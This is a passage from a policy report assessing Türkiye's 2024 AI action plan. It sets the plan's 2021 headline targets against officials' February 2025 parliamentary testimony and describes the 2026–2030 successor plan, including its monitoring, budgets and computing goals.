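| Budget per project | 10 million lira | 15 million lira |
| Response | 26 applications | 16 agencies applied |
| Position in February 2025 | 5 projects had gone ahead | Technical requirements in preparation |

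Fewer than one in five applications to the first call led to a project. The second call was still at step 2 in February 2025, so companies could not yet make offers and no system was close to being finished. The budget per project rose by half between the calls, though not necessarily in real terms.

Action 6.1, as worded, required only new calls, and the 2024 call satisfies it. But Tancan gave only the year, so the Office may have opened the call before the plan existed.

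TÜBİTAK ran a similar scheme for the private sector, in which a company with a problem to solve formed a consortium with a start-up, a university and the AI Institute. In one project, the start-up DataFors and Boğaziçi University were helping the electricity distributor Gediz Elektrik decide where to place transformers and predict when they would fail. In another, Galatasaray University and the start-up Summarify were using a Turkish language model to write multiple-choice questions from course material.

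Some public bodies already used AI that BİLGEM had built. Since October 2024, its speech recognition system had been producing draft minutes for parliament, which stenographers then corrected. Haklıdır put its accuracy at 98–99%. The Ministry of Trade had a system that checked customs declarations in milliseconds, while an officer took about 20 minutes. It once flagged a shipment that turned out to contain only right shoes. The importer was apparently bringing in the left ones separately to pay less tax.

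Action 6.4 called for public bodies to carry out projects like these, but BİLGEM had been doing such work for years, so the plan is hard to credit for them.

### Training

The Digital Transformation Office could report activity in two training programmes, one of which is for public employees. For that programme, the Office wrote a 250-hour AI curriculum and began a pilot at the Ministry of National Defence on 3 December 2024, with a 140-hour workshop due to end in March 2025. Other agencies could then request courses of different lengths.

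The other programme, which the Office started in January 2024, brings together university AI clubs. By February 2025 it had 226 clubs from 110 universities, with more than 60,000 student members. About one in twenty members, 2,987 in all, had received training. The Office was also working with the Council of Higher Education so that universities could accept the courses as electives, which would probably increase the number trained more than further events would.

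TÜBİTAK and the Ministry of National Education were developing AI tools to help teachers prepare lesson plans and materials for grades 1 to 12. Haklıdır's team was building a model for these tools that would follow the Turkish curriculum, so teachers would not have to depend on a foreign service.

### Rules, certification and the stamp

By February 2025, according to Haklıdır, a group of lawyers under the Ministry of Industry and Technology had started preliminary work on aligning Turkish law with the EU's AI Act, and the ministry intended to expand the group into a large working group. Zülküf Uçar, a member for Van, asked whether TÜBİTAK thought Türkiye needed a law like the EU's. Aydın took no position and said TÜBİTAK's role in the strategy was to provide infrastructure, technology and skilled people.

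The Office had drafted a circular on trustworthy AI, with principles of reliability, transparency and accountability for government projects. Tancan expected it to become official soon. A circular is much quicker to issue than a law, but this one would not have covered private companies.

Tancan also listed guidance that other bodies had already issued. In 2024 the Council of Higher Education published an ethical guide to generative AI in research, and the ethics board for public officials set rules for officials' use of AI. Action 4.4 required a different document, a guide from the Ministry of Justice to the legal assessment of AI applications. Haklıdır recommended that the commission consult the ministry's working group on AI law and ethics.

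Certification had progressed further than legislation. In 2024 the Turkish Standards Institute adopted ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, as a Turkish standard. It had since trained auditors and was about to start certifying companies. Haklıdır did not link this to action 6.2, but it is the closest match to the plan's certification programme. The institute could act before parliament because the international standard does not depend on Turkish law. For the same reason, a certificate would not prove that a company complied with the rules Türkiye eventually adopted.

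The trust stamp was still being designed. TÜBİTAK, the Turkish Standards Institute and the Digital Transformation Office were working on it together, although the plan had made only the first two responsible. Auditors would test whether an AI system was trustworthy before awarding the stamp. Haklıdır said the stamp would differ from ordinary certification and be the first of its kind in the world. TÜBİTAK also wanted its audit tools to be more than questionnaires, and one idea was software that would communicate directly with an AI application to assess its accountability.

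The Office had represented Türkiye in negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Türkiye had not signed by February 2025, but Tancan said it would soon.

### Oversight and the change of coordinator

Haklıdır told the commission that the Steering Committee met every three months to review progress, but the Digital Transformation Office counted four meetings since the launch. The Office's count is more reliable because the Office shared the committee's secretariat. At that rate, the committee would meet only once or twice during the 17 months of the 2024 plan.

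One action did involve measuring results. TÜSSİDE, TÜBİTAK's management institute, designed a survey of AI's social and economic effects in five pilot areas and sent it to public bodies and researchers. Its director, Ali Doğan, expected the first findings within three or four months. He warned that effects are much harder to measure than performance because other causes also contribute to them, and he saw the first round partly as a test of the questions.

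In December 2025, the plan's last month, a decree moved responsibility for public-sector AI to the Cyber Security Directorate. The Digital Transformation Office had 14 actions under the plan, and the directorate is the most likely successor for those that concern government itself, such as the public data space and the inventory of public-sector AI projects. The Ministry of Industry and Technology already shared responsibility for national AI rules, and it published the successor plan in 2026.

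## Whether the 2021 targets were met, and how observers judged the effort

Five of the seven headline targets were numerical. The Digital Transformation Office testified to parliament's AI inquiry on 4 February 2025, eleven months before the deadline, and gave a direct figure for only one of them, Türkiye's place in international rankings. The table compares each target with that testimony, which parliament published.

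| Headline target for 2025 | What officials reported in February 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes 5% of GDP | No figure; "perhaps not in 2025" | Not measured |
| 50,000 AI jobs | No figure | Not measured |
| 1,000 AI jobs in central and local government | No figure | Not measured |
| 10,000 people with a postgraduate degree in AI | Programmes and theses, but no count of graduates | Not measured |
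| Priority for local AI in public purchasing | Calls for public-sector projects | No threshold; some activity |
| Active contribution to international rules | Work in the Council of Europe, the OECD and the UN | Met as worded |
| Top 20 in international AI indices | 53rd of 188 and 34th of 83 in 2024 | Missed in the 2024 editions |

### Jobs, graduates and GDP

The officials had plenty of other numbers. Tancan, the Office's acting head, counted 25 undergraduate and 357 postgraduate programmes in AI, 1,326 academics, 3,301 theses, 1,552 projects and 1,004 start-ups. He called them concrete indicators of growth. Three of them correspond to lower-level goals in the 2021 strategy:

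| Measure | Goal for 2025 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 1,000 | 1,004 |
| Postgraduate theses | At least 1,000 | 3,301 |
| Academics working on AI | 5,000 | 1,326 |

By this count, Türkiye reached the start-up goal early but had only about a quarter of the academics it wanted. However, Tancan did not define an AI start-up, and a slightly stricter definition would put the total below 1,000. The thesis total has no starting year, so it may include work from before the strategy.

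None of these figures can show whether the headline targets were met. The number of theses comes closest to measuring graduates, since a student normally writes one per degree. At that rate, 3,301 theses represent about a third of the target of 10,000 graduates. The true number of graduates is probably higher, because Turkish universities also award master's degrees without a thesis, but it would have to be about three times as high to reach the target.

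The number of programmes is even less useful, as a new programme may not have produced any graduates yet. Yunus Emre, a member for Istanbul from the main opposition party, the CHP, asked who would teach in them and whether the state was sending students abroad to train as lecturers. His concern about staffing was reasonable, since 1,326 academics for 382 programmes is about three and a half each. Civelek, the Office's head of coordination, had no figures but offered to send them in writing. He said existing state scholarships gave priority to AI.

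The number of start-ups is also a poor guide to AI employment. Start-ups would need about 50 AI employees each to provide 50,000 jobs on their own, but banks, manufacturers and public bodies also employ AI specialists, and nobody at the hearing had a total for them.

The strategy set a 2025 deadline for the 5% GDP target, but Jülide Sarıeroğlu, a member for Ankara from the governing AKP, pointed out that TÜBİTAK had presented it the day before as a goal for the next ten years. Civelek did not explain the difference. He called 5% a very high share and said that productivity gains in government could not deliver it, so most of the growth would have to come from private companies.

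Civelek thought Türkiye could reach "these ambitious targets" without much delay, though perhaps not in 2025, if its computing, data, skills and legislation improved. The need for better data alone ruled out the original deadline, because his office had just started work on a national data strategy that he expected to take about a year. The office would turn to legislation only after that.

### Why the rankings differ

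The target of a top-20 ranking did not specify an index, but Türkiye missed it by 33 places in Oxford Insights' index and by 14 in Tortoise Media's.

The index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The one from Tortoise, a British news company, compares countries' overall AI capacity, including research, talent and investment. Tancan told the commission that such indices generally cover skilled people, digital infrastructure, innovation and the legal framework, but that the headings vary. Türkiye had no AI law, which probably lowered its score on any index that covered legislation.

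Türkiye was in the top 29% of countries on Oxford Insights' list but only the top 41% on Tortoise's, so its Oxford Insights rank, though lower, was the better result relative to the number of countries ranked. The target, however, was an absolute rank. To reach it in the next edition of either index, Türkiye would have had to overtake at least 14 countries.

### Procurement and international rules

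There is little evidence on procurement. The calls for public-sector projects supported local developers, but that differs from giving their finished products priority when public bodies buy software.

Türkiye has a better record on international rules. It co-sponsored both the American and the Chinese UN resolutions on AI and contributed to the OECD's revision of its AI principles in May 2024. The Office also led the Turkish delegation to the Council of Europe's AI committee.

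According to Şeyma Özcan, the Office's head of international relations, the committee's hardest argument was over whether its convention on AI and human rights should bind private companies as well as public bodies. Türkiye and the European Union wanted the same principles for both. The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Israel and Japan wanted to treat companies separately. The dispute lasted four rounds of negotiation, about a year, and ended in a compromise that lets each country choose how to cover the private sector. Türkiye did not get the result it wanted, but the target required only an active contribution.

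### The written questions

Mustafa Sarıgül, the CHP member who wrote to the Vice President a week after the hearing, sent similar questions to at least two ministers. Each set began with the same list of headline targets.

Sarıgül asked the Vice President about overall progress, GDP, total employment, AI jobs in government, Türkiye's place in the rankings and the use of AI in schools. Sarıgül put five questions to the industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, including one about what the government had done to give local AI products priority in public purchasing. Sarıgül also wrote to the education minister, Yusuf Tekin.

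Tancan had already answered the rankings question by giving both positions on 4 February. The questions on GDP and employment mattered more because the hearing had produced no figures for them. The constitution gives ministers 15 days to reply to a written question, but it is unclear whether any of the three did.

### Judgements of the 2024 plan and of wider policy

Members of the governing party were mostly concerned with delivery. Selman Özboyacı, an AKP member for Konya, suggested that four-year plans might be too long for such a fast-moving field. Tancan joked that AI would probably have to write the next plan so that it wouldn't need constant updating. Sarıeroğlu asked how much the dropped and revised actions had set back the GDP target. Civelek talked about computing and data but did not answer that question, though he conceded that the 2024 update was not enough and that Türkiye would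 need "much more structural" measures.

Other members looked beyond the plan to Turkish AI policy in general:

| Member | Criticism | Official reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yunus Emre, Istanbul | Türkiye had no real bilateral cooperation on AI; the American example was a general leadership visit | Özcan agreed that such cooperation was limited, and said countries first needed a shared understanding of principles such as transparency |
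| Sema Silkin Ün, Denizli | Without AI rules, courts were sometimes powerless to deal with violations of personal rights | İlayda Süer, a policy analyst at the Office, said it had finished translating the EU's AI Act and was preparing a law and regulations |
| Ednan Arslan, İzmir | Private companies could not deliver the 5% without access to public data | Civelek agreed that data had to be shared to create value, but said this always involved a trade-off with privacy and security |
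| Sevilay Çelenk, Diyarbakır | Technology companies had great power and little commitment to democracy; could Turkish civil society act as a counterweight? | Özcan discussed disinformation, social media platforms and NATO |

Özcan's reply to Çelenk is the weakest of the four because it does not assess civil society. Süer's is more useful because she explained that an AI law would not remove the need to revise the rules on liability, product safety and personal data, so even quickly adopting a version of the EU's law would leave some of Silkin Ün's concerns unresolved.

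The inquiry went on to hold 12 meetings and a national summit and to make three study visits, according to TBMM's record of its summing-up session. Its witnesses included Treasury officials and Ufuk Akçiğit, a University of Chicago economist, who appeared at a hearing recorded in separate TBMM minutes.

In an assessment dated 1 April 2026, the Union of Chambers of Turkish Engineers and Architects (TMMOB, 2026) criticised the commission's final report for looking at AI mainly in terms of growth, competitiveness and administrative efficiency. The union wanted a fuller account of the risks to workers, professional autonomy, privacy, gender equality, peace and public oversight. It was judging parliament's work, not the 2024 plan, but its criticism is relevant to later policy because the industry ministry used the commission's report when preparing the successor plan.

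The ministry addressed some of these subjects in the successor plan. The plan includes retraining for people whose jobs AI may replace, with at least 1 million workers to be assessed by 2030, and a national ethics board with members from civil society. The board falls short of strong public oversight because it will only give guidance and pass complaints on, while existing regulators keep the power to impose penalties.

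*Türkiye'de Yapay Zekâ*, published in August 2026 by the Informatics Association of Türkiye (Türkiye Bilişim Derneği), covers the country's AI technology, infrastructure, governance and economy. It presents three possible futures, in which Türkiye adapts to others' technology, becomes a regional specialist, or becomes a "strategic middle power". It also has a section on regular impact measurement and statistics, which four of the headline targets lack.

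### The 2026–2030 plan

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced the successor plan on 13 June 2026, and it took effect on 18 August, about seven and a half months after the strategy and the 2024 plan had both expired. Civelek had said in 2025 that the government would "probably" extend the strategy by a year, but it is unclear whether it formally did so. Work could continue because institutions still had their own legal duties and the 12th Development Plan runs to 2028, but institutions had no current list of AI tasks.

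The new plan has 16 actions instead of 71, in four groups: awareness, use, production and governance. The Ministry of Industry and Technology held workshops with nearly 500 professionals and received more than 2,200 suggestions from the public.

The action plan's account of the previous period is brief and entirely positive. The ministry lists AI lessons in the school curriculum, guidance on personal data, a stronger TRUBA and support for more than 100 AI projects in three years. It gives no completion rate for the 71 actions and no results for the headline targets. It also leaves out BİLGE, which TÜBİTAK had not yet released.

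The plan's executive summary names its main aims, and a share of GDP, a number of AI jobs and a place in the rankings are not among them. The closest equivalents to the old targets are:

| 2021 headline target | Closest aim in the new plan |
|---|---|
| 5% of GDP | More than 1 trillion lira in economic value; at least $10 billion in mostly private investment |
| 50,000 AI jobs | 100,000 professionals trained to apply AI in their own fields |
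| 1,000 AI jobs in government | A senior manager responsible for AI in public institutions |
| 10,000 people with a postgraduate degree | 10,000 "advanced AI experts" |
| Priority in public purchasing | A catalogue of proven local products; at least 2% of the public investment budget for AI |
| Contribution to international rules | An active role in setting standards at the OECD, the G20 and the UN |
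| Top 20 in AI indices | Regional leadership |

Although both targets are 10,000, the new one is much easier to reach because participants will not need a postgraduate degree. It is for a modular training programme, due to finish by the end of 2027, that is open to third- and fourth-year engineering students and young working engineers. As a check on quality, at least 70% of graduates should go on to work in AI or develop AI products.

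The economic aim is also more modest. Türkiye's GDP in 2024 was more than 40 trillion lira, so 5% would have been over 2 trillion lira in that year alone. The new target is half that for the whole plan, and the ministry does not explain how it will measure "economic value". The procurement aim is more concrete than the old one. The ministry promises new rules so that public bodies can buy AI products that have already worked elsewhere in government.

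The most ambitious targets are for computing. Türkiye aims to have at least 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030. A separate programme will give researchers, start-ups and small firms time on graphics processors, starting at 2 million processor-hours a year and rising to at least 20 million by the end of 2028. The higher figure equals about 2,300 processors running continuously, which is realistic for a public programme. Elsewhere in the plan, however, the annual figure is 10 million hours.

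For public data, the action plan aims for at least three pilot data spaces with 25 shared datasets between them. The 2021 strategy had expected 50 institutions to be in the Public Data Space by 2025, so the return to pilots suggests that much of the work was still unfinished.

The new plan also clears up an ambiguity in the 2024 plan about other Turkic languages. According to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Türkiye's new AI action plan*, Erdoğan said Türkiye would work with the Organization of Turkic States on a joint language model covering the Oghuz (including Turkish), Kipchak (including Kazakh) and Karluk (including Uzbek) branches.

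The biggest improvement is in monitoring. The 2024 plan had no budgets, separate deadlines or measures of success. The ministry has now promised all three, along with public progress reports:

- **Deadlines:** many tasks are due within 6, 12 or 24 months. The first six-month tasks include a national computing strategy and the first call for processor time.
- **Indicators:** each action will have a starting value, annual targets, a data source and a unit responsible for reporting. The ministry intends to measure results as well as activity, for example what people learn on a course and not only how many attend.
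- **Budgets:** the plan includes a research fund of at least 10 billion lira and a growth fund of 15 billion. Annual implementation plans will set out the cost and funding of each action.
- **Publication:** a public website will show progress and spending for every action. The first progress report is due within 12 months of publication, and each reporting round will include an independent assessment.

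Much of this has been promised but not yet done. The ministry describes the budget framework and success indicators for each action as clear, but has left most of the costs and starting values for later documents. It also calls for a single responsible institution, yet shares the lead with the Cyber Security Directorate on data, regulation and access to processors. A planned table of responsibilities should at least show who decides, who carries out the work and who only needs to be consulted, which the 2024 plan did not do.

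The President will chair a new National AI Board at the top of the system, whereas the Vice President chaired the old Steering Committee. The board can settle disputes between institutions and direct large investments, so it should have more authority than the committee had over ministries that are slow to share data or money.
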